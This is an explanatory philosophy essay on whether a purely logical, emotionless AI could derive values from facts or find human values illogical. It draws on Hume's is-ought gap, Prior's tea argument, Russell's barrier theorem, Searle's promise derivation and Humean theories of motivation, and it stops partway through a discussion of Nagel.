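# Would a purely logical AI find human values illogical, and can values exist without emotion?

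## What the question asks

A purely logical agent is an imagined reasoner that accepts only what logic requires and has no emotions. Fiction made the figure familiar, especially through Spock, the half-human, half-Vulcan officer in *Star Trek*. Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence to be similar, reasoning without feeling anything and finding human love and morality illogical.

The idea behind this picture is far older than computers. In *Why Spock could never have evolved*, Dylan Evans describes what he calls the negative view of emotion, held by many Western thinkers from Plato onwards, that emotions obstruct intelligent action or, at best, do no harm. On this view, a creature that lost its emotions should become more intelligent, as the Vulcans supposedly did. Cases that fit the view are easy to find. Evans gives the example of a man whose pride makes him answer a gang's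 insult and risk a beating when he could have walked away. In Scientific American's *The Cognitive Science of Star Trek*, Jag Bhalla describes a film scene in which Captain Kirk, in serious trouble, wishes he could choose not to feel. Bhalla thinks the wish is futile because people have no more direct control over their feelings than over their digestion. That may well be true of people, but it leaves open what a machine would be like if its designers never gave it feelings.

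Plato had a richer idea of reason than the one Spock represents. Gary Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that, for Plato, the rational part of the soul has desires of its own. It wants the good and ranks what is worth having. For David Hume, reason only establishes what is true and works out how to satisfy desires that come from elsewhere. The popular picture borrows from both philosophers. It ranks reason above passion, as Plato did, but limits reason to the role Hume gave it.

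Evans defends the opposite view, that a being like Spock would do better than people in some circumstances but worse overall. He argues that complex traits rarely evolve unless they bring some advantage, so emotions must at some point have helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. This inference is reasonable for animals but much weaker for designed systems, because an engineer might secure the same advantages by other means. Evans may also be unfair to *Star Trek*. Readers replied that the Vulcans have emotions but repress them by following a philosophy, and that the series has many plots where Spock's logic falls short until his more emotional colleagues help.

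### Three claims in one picture

People tend to accept or reject the picture whole, although it contains three separate claims:

- Logic can supply values, so that a reasoner who began with none could derive some by inference alone.
- A logical observer would find human beings inconsistent.
- Goals and values can exist without emotion.

None of these entails another. A machine with no values could catch people contradicting themselves, much as proof-checking software flags a faulty proof, so human inconsistency is no evidence that values come from logic. A machine could also pursue a goal without feeling anything and get that goal entirely from its designers. Even if someone proved by logic alone that cruelty is wrong, it would still be an open question whether a reasoner without emotion would care about the proof.

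### Four things "illogical" can mean

Suppose a mother runs into a burning house to save her child, and a bystander calls this illogical. What fault is he accusing her of?

A purely logical AI might accuse a parent who runs into a burning house of contradicting herself. Suppose she believes that nobody who enters the house will come out alive, that she is entering it, and that she will come out alive. Logic alone shows that those three beliefs cannot all be true. *Structural Rationality*, by Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, classes such conflicts as failures of coherence and notes that an observer can recognise them without knowing anything about the person's situation. But running into a fire is not in itself a contradiction, and most parents who do it probably hold no such set of beliefs and go in thinking that they might die.

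The bystander might instead mean that she is going about it badly. She wants the child out alive and knows that the staircase has collapsed and that a ladder is leaning against the bedroom window, but she runs for the front door, so her action does not serve her own aim. In a closely related case, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip also count as incoherent, a person intends an end, believes that some step is necessary for it, and does not intend that step.

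Or she may have her facts wrong, because she doesn't know that the child is safe at a neighbour's. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar case in which someone who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin and sets about mixing it with tonic. The drinker's intention fits her aim, given what she believes, but she needs information that logic can't provide.

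The bystander may also simply not want what she wants. He might put his own survival first, or he might count lives and think that a small chance of saving one child cannot justify the danger to a woman with two more children at home. She would accept far worse odds than he would. She need not have contradicted herself, chosen a poor route or misread the facts, so when he calls her illogical, he describes a difference in values as an error in reasoning. Much of the popular picture's persuasiveness seems to come from the same confusion, because the audience sees that the imagined machine does not share a human concern and concludes that the concern is contradictory.

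### The terms, and what people mistake them for

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. On the usual account, given in *The Normative Status of Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusion follows when the form of the argument guarantees that it is true if the premises are. Logic does not determine which premises to accept. Gilbert Harman's *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) explains why logic also differs from reasoning, which is the revision of one's beliefs. Suppose someone believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*. Logically, *q* follows, but if *q* is absurd, it may be more sensible to give up *p* or the conditional than to believe *q*. Even if *q* is acceptable, it may be too trivial to bother with, since any belief has endless consequences and a finite mind cannot hold them all.

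Beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together. False or poorly supported beliefs can still be consistent, as those of a believer in astrology may be. Inconsistency also does not always need to be fixed at once. Harman observes that a rational person who knows she is fallible ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false. Her beliefs then cannot all be true, because if all the others are true, this one is false. But deciding that she is never wrong would hardly make her more reasonable.

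Preferences can be inconsistent in a looser sense, when they break a stated rule. The standard example is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Preferences are not true or false in the way that beliefs are, so anyone who criticises people for breaking such a rule needs to justify the rule.

Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. It is narrower than good sense, which most people would say also covers the choice of goals. The Stanford entry on the subject includes a madman whose attitudes are entirely consistent with one another. He wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient to start it, and intends to press the button.

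A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something wanted as a means. The mother wants to get through the door to reach the child, but she wants the child alive not as a means to anything else. A final goal need not be the most important goal or the last one achieved. Hearing birdsong is a final goal for someone mildly fond of it, while saving for a pension is usually an instrumental goal, even though it may take forty years of effort.

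Desire is the term most likely to cause confusion, because in ordinary speech it suggests a feeling. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself some, but she will also find the thought of tea pleasant, feel an urge if the tea is slow in coming, and notice her mind going back to it. On the most widely held theory, only the disposition to act is essential to desire. The crude version of this theory implies that a woman with a tendency to stutter wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version in which desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Philip Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account, which defines desire by the role it plays with belief in producing action and leaves feeling aside.

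That definition doesn't exclude machines. A rival theory defines desire as a disposition to take pleasure in one thing and displeasure in its absence, so by definition an agent incapable of pleasure and displeasure wants nothing. The looser, action-based definition is better for asking whether goals need emotion, because it doesn't settle the question in advance. It may still describe human beings incompletely. Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates desires that involve affect from bare goal states, and holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions.

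To value something is to treat it as good or worth pursuing, and a value system is an ordered set of such commitments. An agent's valuing something does not settle whether it is good. Watson's examples show that valuing something differs from desiring it. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly feels a desire to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he sees no good in doing so, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. In more ordinary cases, a person values what she desires, but less than the strength of her desire would suggest. Yet Watson also thinks that some values depend on appetites. People value eating partly as a pleasure, and it would not be one if they never felt hunger. A creature without a stomach might see no value in eating, and neither it nor the people who disagree would be making a logical mistake.

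Emotion has no agreed definition. *Emotion* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. Her fear includes an evaluation (the bear is dangerous), bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which of these are essential. One tradition identifies emotions with feelings, another with evaluations, and a third with motivational states.

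Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, so it is at most one part of an emotion such as fear. It also occurs without emotion, as in the unpleasantness of a stubbed toe.

The disagreement over ingredients affects whether a machine counts as having emotions. A robot might classify the bear as dangerous and back away, feeling nothing. Someone who takes emotions to be feelings will say that the robot has no fear, but someone who takes them to be evaluations or motives has to explain why its response isn't fear or else accept that it is. "Without emotion" might therefore mean without any felt experience or, much more strictly, without anything that functions as fear does.

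### Logical parts and illogical behaviour

The popular picture also assumes that a computer would resemble Spock just because it is a computer. Its circuits follow exact rules, so its conclusions should be logical. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, attacked this inference in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He argued that it confuses how a machine works inside with how it behaves. His example is Edgar Allan Poe, who reasoned that a real machine would never make a mistake, so a chess-playing "machine" that did not always win must be a fraud. The machine did conceal a human player, but Poe's argument was still bad. Exact instructions can produce bad reasoning. For example, a programmer could write a few faultless lines of code that make a computer print "all swans are white" and then "this swan is black".

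Minsky also doubted that logic plays a large part in thinking. Solving a problem often means generating ideas and then testing them. Logic can help with the testing by ruling out invalid conclusions, but it doesn't help in choosing which ideas to try. He compared it to grammar, which separates well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones but doesn't help a speaker decide what to say. A logical system without a goal, he wrote, would generate pointless truths forever, such as "P or not P". He offers no experimental evidence, but the argument is hard to refute, and Harman's worry about cluttering the mind with trivial consequences also supports it. The argument counts against the purely logical agent as a design, since nothing in logic would determine what the agent should think about next.

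Present AI systems are even further from the purely logical agent in this picture. Developers make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training a very large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. They then train it further, on example answers and on scores for its own attempts, until it answers questions and carries out tasks roughly as they want. The writing that shapes the model is full of people's moral opinions, expressions of feeling and contradictions, so what it writes about human values does not come from an outsider that started with logical axioms alone.

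## Whether values can be deduced by logic from facts

A purely logical agent that knows many facts but begins with no values could acquire values only by deducing them from those facts. Many philosophers since David Hume have held that values cannot be deduced from facts. The simple form of this claim is false, as the logician Arthur Prior argued in 1960, but logicians have since proved several more careful versions.

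### What logic leaves open about belief

Even an agent that cared only about facts would need more than logic. Harman argued that logic does not settle which consequences to draw or when to give up a premise instead. Suppose a woman believes that every shop in her street opens on Sundays and that the bakery is in her street, but finds the bakery shut on a Sunday. She could give up the generalisation, decide that the bakery is round the corner, or suspect that it is Monday. Any of these would make her beliefs consistent again. Harman thinks that simplicity and conservatism, a preference for keeping the beliefs one already has, play a role here, and that this role has a practical justification. His *Notes on Practical Reasoning* adds that probability theory and decision theory are not theories of the reasoning process either.

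Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes another gap, between accepting an argument's premises and accepting its conclusion. In this dialogue about an argument from Euclid, the Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, writes it down and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

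On the usual reading, Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as one more thing to believe. A reasoner has to apply the rule, which is different from accepting more sentences. Programmers have to build at least one rule into how proof-checking software operates, because rules stored only as sentences would produce nothing. So the purely logical agent would need more than true premises to reach even its first conclusion about a triangle.

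### Hume's passage

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that in every system of morality he had met, the author began with ordinary claims about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switched to using "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume thought that an "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", so the author needed to explain how it could follow from claims of an entirely different kind. The is-ought gap, or Hume's Law, is the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows by logic from purely factual premises.

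Nearly everyone agrees that setting fire to cats causes them agony and that people ought not to do it. The second claim follows from the first only with a further premise, such as that people ought not to cause agony for fun. This premise is so widely shared that most readers supply it without noticing, but an agent that started with no values would not have it.

Charles Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought*, an article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that Hume was arguing against the respectable opinion of his day, which held that moral truths could be demonstrated. They would then have to be self-evident or follow from something self-evident. Hume believed he had already ruled out self-evident moral truths, chiefly by arguing that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The is-ought passage ruled out deducing moral truths from other self-evident truths. He could be brief because his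 readers had learnt from their logic textbooks that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing that isn't already in its premises.

It matters whether Hume meant logic alone or logic together with definitions. Most people would conclude from "Fritz is a bachelor" that Fritz has no wife. This inference depends on the meaning of "bachelor", since it has the same logical form as the bad argument "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers". It becomes logically valid only if we add the premise that no bachelor has a wife. Pigden calls such a premise, which is true by definition and links two sets of terms, an analytic bridge principle.

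He argues that Hume denied only that logic alone leads from facts to morals. Hume proposed a bridge principle between them when he defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". If that definition is right, anyone can discover which traits are virtues by finding out what well-informed and unbiased people approve of. Pigden, in *Comments on ‘Hume’s Master Argument’*, remarks that an astute enough Martian anthropologist could do it, even if she had never felt approval or disapproval.

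The Martian is about as close as Hume's philosophy comes to a purely logical agent with moral knowledge. But she would get that knowledge from observing human feelings, and she would need Hume's definition of virtue to do it. Pigden rejects this definition because he thinks well-informed and impartial people could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue, which would be impossible if "virtue" just meant what such people approve of.

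### Tea-drinking and New Zealanders

Prior, a New Zealander, had defended the gap as a young man. In *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960) he attacked it using nothing but logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a 2023 book of that title by the philosopher Gillian Russell, condenses the attack into two arguments. Here is the one that starts from a fact about tea:

1. The English drink tea.
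2. Therefore, either the English drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

An either-or sentence is true if at least one side of it is true, so the premise guarantees the conclusion. The companion argument starts by denying the fact:

1. The English do not drink tea.
2. Either the English drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

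This is valid too, because ruling out one side of an either-or sentence leaves the other. The English do drink tea, but a false premise doesn't make an argument invalid, and the gap is a claim about what follows from what.

Whether or not the either-or sentence is a moral claim, one of the two arguments derives an "ought" from an "is". If the sentence is a moral claim, the argument from the popularity of tea has a factual premise and a moral conclusion. If it isn't, the argument for shooting New Zealanders has two factual premises and a plainly moral conclusion.

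A defender of the gap might answer that mixed sentences belong to neither class. Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, proved a version of Hume's Law that classifies them this way. Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, accepts an objection to it from Peter Vranas. Getting from "the English do not drink tea" to "every New Zealander ought to be shot" requires a normative premise, and "if the English do not drink tea, every New Zealander ought to be shot" is the kind of premise needed. That sentence is logically equivalent to Prior's either-or, so a law that does not cover it leaves out part of what people meant by the gap.

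Still, someone who learns that the English drink tea learns nothing from it about how to treat New Zealanders. Prior's colleague J. M. Shorter complained that the "oughts" in these conclusions are useless to anyone deciding what to do. The later repairs turn his complaint into a provable claim.

### The idle "ought"

In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Pigden argues that the "ought" in Prior's conclusion is vacuous. An expression is vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument stays valid when any other expression of the same grammatical type replaces it. From the fact that the English drink tea, it also follows that either they drink tea or every New Zealander is a hedgehog, and that either they drink tea or every New Zealander ought *not* to be shot, because any words of the right grammatical type could come after "or".

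His amended law is that a non-logical word can occur in the conclusion of a valid argument without being vacuous only if it also occurs in the premises. This follows because a logically valid argument holds whatever its non-logical words mean. If "ought" occurs only in the conclusion, changing its meaning doesn't affect the premises, and the argument must still hold. Any other word of the same type could therefore replace "ought" there, which makes "ought" vacuous.

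In the argument for shooting New Zealanders, by contrast, the "ought" is not idle, because the conclusion no longer follows if we put "is a hedgehog" in the conclusion alone. But the argument does not break the amended law, because the "ought" also occurs in a premise.

All of this assumes that "ought" is not itself a logical word, like "not" or "all". Deontic logic, the study of inferences about obligation and permission, usually treats it as one. Most deontic systems include the principle that nothing both ought to be so and ought not to be so. A principle of logic follows from any premises, including purely factual ones, and the "ought" in this one is not replaceable. Replacing "ought to" with "might" makes the principle false, since a coin might land heads and might not.

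Pigden answers that deontic logic isn't really logic. In Greek tragedy, Orestes had a duty to kill his mother Clytemnestra because she had murdered his father, and a duty not to kill her because she was his mother. Such dilemmas may never really arise, but Pigden argues that people can conceive of one without misunderstanding the word "ought", so a principle that excludes them is a substantive claim about morality. Even the rules that look most like a logic of duty would therefore contain moral assumptions.

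Gerhard Schurz, in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), found a way to keep both deontic logic and the gap between "is" and "ought". As Pigden explains it, Schurz holds "ought" fixed and varies what comes after it. Any purely factual premises that yielded the conclusion "if power necessarily corrupts, we ought to eschew power" would also yield "if power necessarily corrupts, we ought *not* to eschew power". Purely factual premises therefore never yield an "ought" that favours one action over its opposite.

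This result holds for logics without bridge principles such as "ought implies can", which connect what ought to be with what is or could be. When Schurz added the most plausible of these principles, he could still prove that an "ought" follows only where the corresponding "is" also follows, so an "ought" derived this way could never require anything to change.

### Russell's barrier theorem

Like Schurz, Russell treats "ought" as a logical word. But she classifies a sentence by what its truth depends on, so she does not need to begin with an agreed list of moral words. Logicians show that a conclusion does not follow by finding a model, or imagined setup, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Russell's models contain possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. She marks one world as actual and also marks some as "superb", meaning that they meet the model's moral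 standard. "It ought to be that *q*" is true in a model when *q* is true in every superb world.

Next she holds the worlds and all the facts in them fixed and changes only which worlds count as superb. She defines a sentence as normative if some such change can turn it from true to false.

For example, suppose the premises are that Ann has a spare loaf and that Ben is hungry, and the proposed conclusion is that Ann ought to give Ben the loaf. Both premises can be true in a world where she gives him the loaf and in a world where she keeps it. The conclusion is true if only the first world is ideal and false if only the second is, but the premises are true either way. So the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Further facts about Ben's hunger wouldn't help, because they too would stay true whichever world was ideal.

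The theorem generalises the example. A normative conclusion does not follow from a set of premises that is not normative, unless the conclusion stays true under every choice of superb worlds in every model where the premises are true. To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model where the premises are true and changing which worlds are superb makes the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are not normative. The altered model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

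Prior's mixed sentence is normative on this definition because, in a model where the English do not drink tea, its truth depends on which worlds are superb. But in a model where they do, the sentence is true whatever the moral standard, so the argument from the popularity of tea falls under the exception. The premises of the argument for shooting New Zealanders together are already normative, so the theorem does not apply to that argument.

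The exception also covers a case that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can" and Ann cannot give Ben a loaf, then it is not true that she ought to, so a fact settles a question about duty. To face this objection, Russell deliberately makes the substantive assumption that the superb worlds in the models are always among the possible ones. If Ann gives Ben a loaf in no possible world, she therefore does so in no superb world either.

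The exception would give the purely logical agent little guidance. Any conclusion that the exception permits is true under every moral standard that the model allows, so a saint and a sadist could both accept it. The agent might learn that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but it would still have no reason to prefer one possible action to another.

If the facts determine which worlds are superb, Russell's changes describe impossible situations. Many philosophers believe that nobody could alter the wrongness of a cruel act while leaving everything else about it the same, and they may be right. But Pigden points out in his review that the connection between the facts and the wrongness, even if it is necessary, is not a truth of logic. The agent would have to learn of it in some other way, as chemists had to learn that water is H₂O.

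Russell prefers her proof mainly because the same theorem covers four other limits on inference that hardly anyone disputes. For instance, premises about particular things do not entail general conclusions, and premises about the past do not entail conclusions about the future. Pigden illustrates the first limit with the Cambridge spies, British agents of the Soviet Union. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model containing only Burgess and Maclean, but false once one adds Blunt, who stayed in Britain. "Burgess fled to Russia" stays true however many spies one adds. Pigden's own repair cannot explain this case because "all" is a logical word. He calls Russell's book brilliant and accepts that it proves its version of Hume's Law, though he says he has criticisms to make later.

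### Searle's promise

Prior's examples are artificial. The American philosopher John Searle wanted one from ordinary life, and Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered this:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
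5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle added premises to connect the statements. The step from 1 to 2 needs a fact about English usage and some facts about the occasion, such as that both men are conscious and speaking seriously and that Jones isn't acting in a play. The step to 3 relies on what Searle took to be a definition, that promising is placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps rely on what he regarded as tautologies: other things being equal, people who place themselves under an obligation are under one, and they ought to do what they are under an obligation to do.

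Critics have challenged nearly every step. Sikora (1975) accepted that a promise creates at least a prima facie obligation, but denied that facts alone can establish that a person has promised. Thomson and Thomson (1964), in *How not to derive ‘ought’ from ‘is’*, challenged the steps from 3 to 5. The worry is that "other things being equal" conceals a moral judgement. If Jones's five dollars would save a relative from starving, somebody has to decide whether that matters more than keeping the promise.

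Searle replied that the condition holds whenever nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, and that often nobody can. If that failed, he would move the phrase "other things being equal" into the conclusion, which would then say that, other things being equal, Jones ought to pay. In a longer paper also called *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden thinks that this second reply answers the Thomsons' objection, because the qualified conclusion is still a moral claim.

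He finds a more damaging objection in R. M. Hare's *The Promising Game* (1964), which treats promising as an institution with rules. William Godwin, a radical writer of the 1790s, understood those rules and denied that they bind anyone. He argued that people ought to do what is just and not do what is unjust, whatever they have promised. Godwin may well have been wrong, but he wasn't confused about the word "promise" the way someone who looks for married bachelors is confused about "bachelor".

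Pigden adds a parallel from duelling. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of scheming against Protestant liberties, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. Winchelsea then had an obligation, under the rules of duelling, to fight or apologise. Many people at the time thought duelling barbaric, and they could accept that he had this obligation under the rules without accepting that he ought to fight.

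The disputed step therefore depends on what "obligation" means. If it means an obligation under the rules of promising, Jones has one at 3, but 5 follows only if people morally ought to obey those rules, which is a moral premise. If it means a moral obligation, the problem is the earlier step from 2 to 3, which relies on a supposed definition that Godwin could reject without misusing any words.

Searle would have disagreed. He compared "Ought one to keep one's promises?" to asking whether triangles have three sides, and said that whether to have the institution of promising at all is a separate question. He also said a duel is not a fair parallel, because obligation requires consent and Winchelsea had not consented. Pigden replies that Orestes never consented to his duties either, and he quotes Hume's remark that people all over the world have believed they were born owing obedience to a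 prince. The triangle comparison seems to support only a conclusion about what the rules require, and someone who wonders whether Jones morally ought to pay already knows what they require.

Searle also considered an anthropologist who repeats the whole derivation but means by its conclusion only that, according to the Anglo-Saxons, Jones ought to pay. He replied, correctly, that being able to read the argument as a report does not make the original invalid. But a purely logical agent could accept the argument only as a report. It could learn the rules of promising as it might learn the rules of chess, and work out what they require of everyone, without agreeing that anyone ought to follow them.

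Even if Searle were right about promises, he would have shown that we can get from facts to values through the meanings of words, not through logic alone. "Jones promised" and "Jones sneezed" have the same logical form, so any obligation that follows from the first depends on what "promised" means.

### Moral truth and moral knowledge

Some philosophers have taken the gap as evidence for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements do not state facts but express feelings or issue commands. Pigden, in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, reconstructs their reasoning as an inference to the best explanation. They hold that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" because moral words differ fundamentally from factual ones. Pigden offers a simpler explanation, that valid arguments never introduce new non-logical content except idly. For the same reason, nobody can deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs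 from premises that don't contain the word, even if they describe small spiny animals that get run over. But nobody infers that there are no facts about hedgehogs. Pigden makes a similar point about Russell's theorem. A general claim about the Cambridge spies does not follow from claims about particular spies, but it is still true or false.

Pigden is an error theorist, meaning he thinks moral judgements are meant to state facts but fail because there are no moral facts. But he doesn't think the is-ought gap is any reason to believe this.

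No record of past sunrises entails that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume insisted on this, but he still thought that people should rely on experience. Moral claims don't follow from factual ones either, but that alone doesn't show that nobody knows any moral claims to be true. The comparison doesn't explain how anyone would come to know them, though. People can check their predictions about the sun each morning, but it is much less clear what would count as checking a moral belief.

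Schurz gives the gap more weight. According to Pigden, Schurz traces it to features of "ought" and similar expressions, and thinks ethical argument cannot single out one true position among the many possible moral attitudes. Pigden used to worry that Schurz's theorem might support non-cognitivism after all. In deontic logic, what ought to be so depends on what happens in ideal worlds, not on how things actually are, perhaps because moral judgements prescribe rather than describe.

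Pigden later changed his mind, rightly I think, because the theorem also covers expressions such as "Smith believes that". "Smith believes that it is raining" does not entail that it is raining, and the fact that it is raining does not entail that Smith believes it is raining. But a report of Smith's belief is still an ordinary statement of fact.

These proofs concern deduction from facts, which is only part of what people mean by reason. A philosopher who bases morality on what it is reasonable to do can accept all of these proofs, as long as being reasonable takes more than drawing valid conclusions from neutral premises. For example, Alan Gewirth's argument for moral duties starts from what agents must accept about their own purposes.

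## Whether reason alone can set a goal

Even an agent that had learned what it ought to do might not do it. Hume had a separate argument about what moves people to act, and it bears on whether reason, in any sense of the word, can give an agent a goal. He denied that reason and passion fight for control of a person, and wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He was attacking an older view that they do fight and that reason deserves to win. Mattey, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces that view back to Plato's *Republic* and the Stoics.

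### Hume's premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* finds three arguments in the *Treatise*. Together they run roughly like this:

1. By reasoning, people discover either how ideas relate to each other, as in arithmetic, or how things are in the world, above all what causes what.
2. Arithmetic alone never makes anyone act.
3. Knowledge of causes doesn't either, if a person is indifferent to both the cause and the effect.
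4. So reasoning alone never makes anyone act. It can't hold anyone back either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse.
5. A passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false and cannot contradict a truth.
6. So a passion is never contrary to reason, except in the loose sense that it may rest on a false belief.

Hume's example for the second premise is a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt. Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, uses the same example for the third. If the merchant no longer cares whether his business is ruined, it makes no difference to him that a certain payment would satisfy his creditors. He has to want to pay them, or at least to escape bankruptcy, before that fact can affect what he does.

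The first four premises are about what causes action, while the fifth is about criticism. Hume treats a belief as a kind of copy of how things are, so the belief that a bridge is safe is mistaken if the bridge is rotten. He thought that a passion copies nothing, so it can't be mistaken. This seems overstated, since a thirsty woman wants something in particular. Pigden, for example, thinks a desire includes a representation of the situation the person wants. But it still seems true that a desire isn't mistaken just because it is unfulfilled. A woman who wants a drink isn't claiming to have one, so her empty glass doesn't show that she is wrong.

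Hume may have had doubts himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his later *Enquiry* on morals he briefly asserts that reason alone moves nobody but doesn't argue for it, and he leaves out the argument that passions represent nothing. He kept some of the *Treatise*'s related arguments that morality does not come from reason alone, but shortened them and moved them to an appendix. Millican, in *Hume*, suggests that he may have realised some of those were defective. Millican also warns against reading Hume's line that reason is the slave of the passions as contempt for reason. Hume says in the *Enquiry* that reason has a considerable share in moral judgement, because people praise many qualities for being useful and have to work out which ones are.

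### The scratched finger

Hume's best-known illustration is that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. In the passage, which Hume Texts Online reproduces, a passion can be unreasonable only if it depends on something that doesn't exist or if the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Suppose the man is about to press a button that he believes will destroy the world and spare him the scratch. He would be making the first mistake if he wrongly expected to survive in comfort, and the second if the button wouldn't prevent the scratch. Even then, Hume thinks the fault strictly lies in the belief, and the passion will give way once the person sees the truth.

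But suppose the man knows all the facts: the button works, everyone will die, including him, and the scratch would have healed within days. He still prefers to press it. According to Hume, nobody could show him a fact he has missed or a faulty step in his reasoning. Hume could still call him wicked without accusing him of a reasoning error, because he thought that people identify vice through the disapproval they feel when they consider someone's character.

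Hume adds that it isn't contrary to reason either for him to choose his own total ruin to save a stranger from the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. His claim therefore neither defends selfishness nor makes prudence a demand of reason.

Interpreters disagree about whether Hume thought reason at least requires people to take the means to their ends. Suppose the man wants above all to protect his finger, knows that the gloves on the table would protect it, and leaves them there. Some interpreters think Hume would call this contrary to reason. Others think he wouldn't, because he denied that actions can conform to reason or conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never says whether such a failure is contrary to reason. If the second group is right, a purely logical agent could want something, know how to get it,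 and do nothing to get it without making any mistake. It would be incoherent by the standards that Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe, but it would not contradict itself, since all its beliefs could be true.

### Calm passions

Hume used "passions" to cover desires, aversions and bodily appetites as well as fear and joy. In an earlier passage on Hume Texts Online, he divides the passions and similar impressions into calm and violent ones, though he admits the division is far from exact. A calm passion may cause so little disturbance that people overlook it and attribute its effects to reason.

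A woman who gets out of a warm bed at six to finish her tax return, feeling no particular excitement about it, might say that reason overcame her laziness. Hume would say that a calm desire, perhaps for her own long-term good, was stronger than her desire to stay in bed.

Hume's argument therefore requires a desire, but not an emotion in the everyday sense, such as agitation, tenderness or fear. Hume did connect motivation with feeling, since he thought most of the passions that move people to act arise from present or expected pleasure or pain. But the argument from the merchant doesn't depend on that. It would work equally well if the merchant's desire to pay his creditors were just a disposition to pay them.

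Calm passions make the theory suspiciously easy to defend. Whenever someone acts without noticeable feeling, a follower of Hume can say that they had a calm desire that nobody noticed. Hume's followers need a better reason to think a desire is always present.

### The shopping list

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains an example that philosophers have used to distinguish desires from beliefs. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the man has bought margarine. His mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing his list. The detective's mistake is in his record, so he should change it.

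Philosophers call this contrast a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's record because it is supposed to fit the world. A desire is more like the shopping list because the person who has it tries to make the world fit it.

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) uses this contrast to argue that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and any such state is a desire. Smith explains direction of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose that belief when he sees an empty shelf, but if he wants milk, he tends to keep wanting it and go to the shop.

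The modern form of the Humean theory of motivation holds that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. It doesn't rely on Hume's claim that passions represent nothing, and it doesn't mention feeling.

Some critics reply that one state could have both directions of fit. They think that a kind person's belief that a friend needs help both describes the friend's situation and moves the person to help. Humeans answer that the belief can remain without the motivation, as when someone in a deep depression still believes that his friend needs help but no longer feels moved to give any. This is good evidence that the belief and the motivation are separate states in him, but weaker evidence that they must be separate in everyone.

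If Smith is right, a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason. His argument leaves open whether reasoning produced that desire, and if it did, reason could still set goals.

### Desires that start with a belief

Thomas Nagel had already made this point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Hunger just comes over a person, but someone who wants to go shopping because they found nothing appetising in the fridge has acquired that desire for a reason. Nagel calls the second kind of desire "motivated". He accepts that whoever acts must want to, but he thinks this sometimes follows trivially from their being moved by a consideration. If a man takes out a pension because he realises that he will need money in old age, then of course he wants to provide for his old age. It does not follow that he already had this desire and merely realised how to satisfy it.

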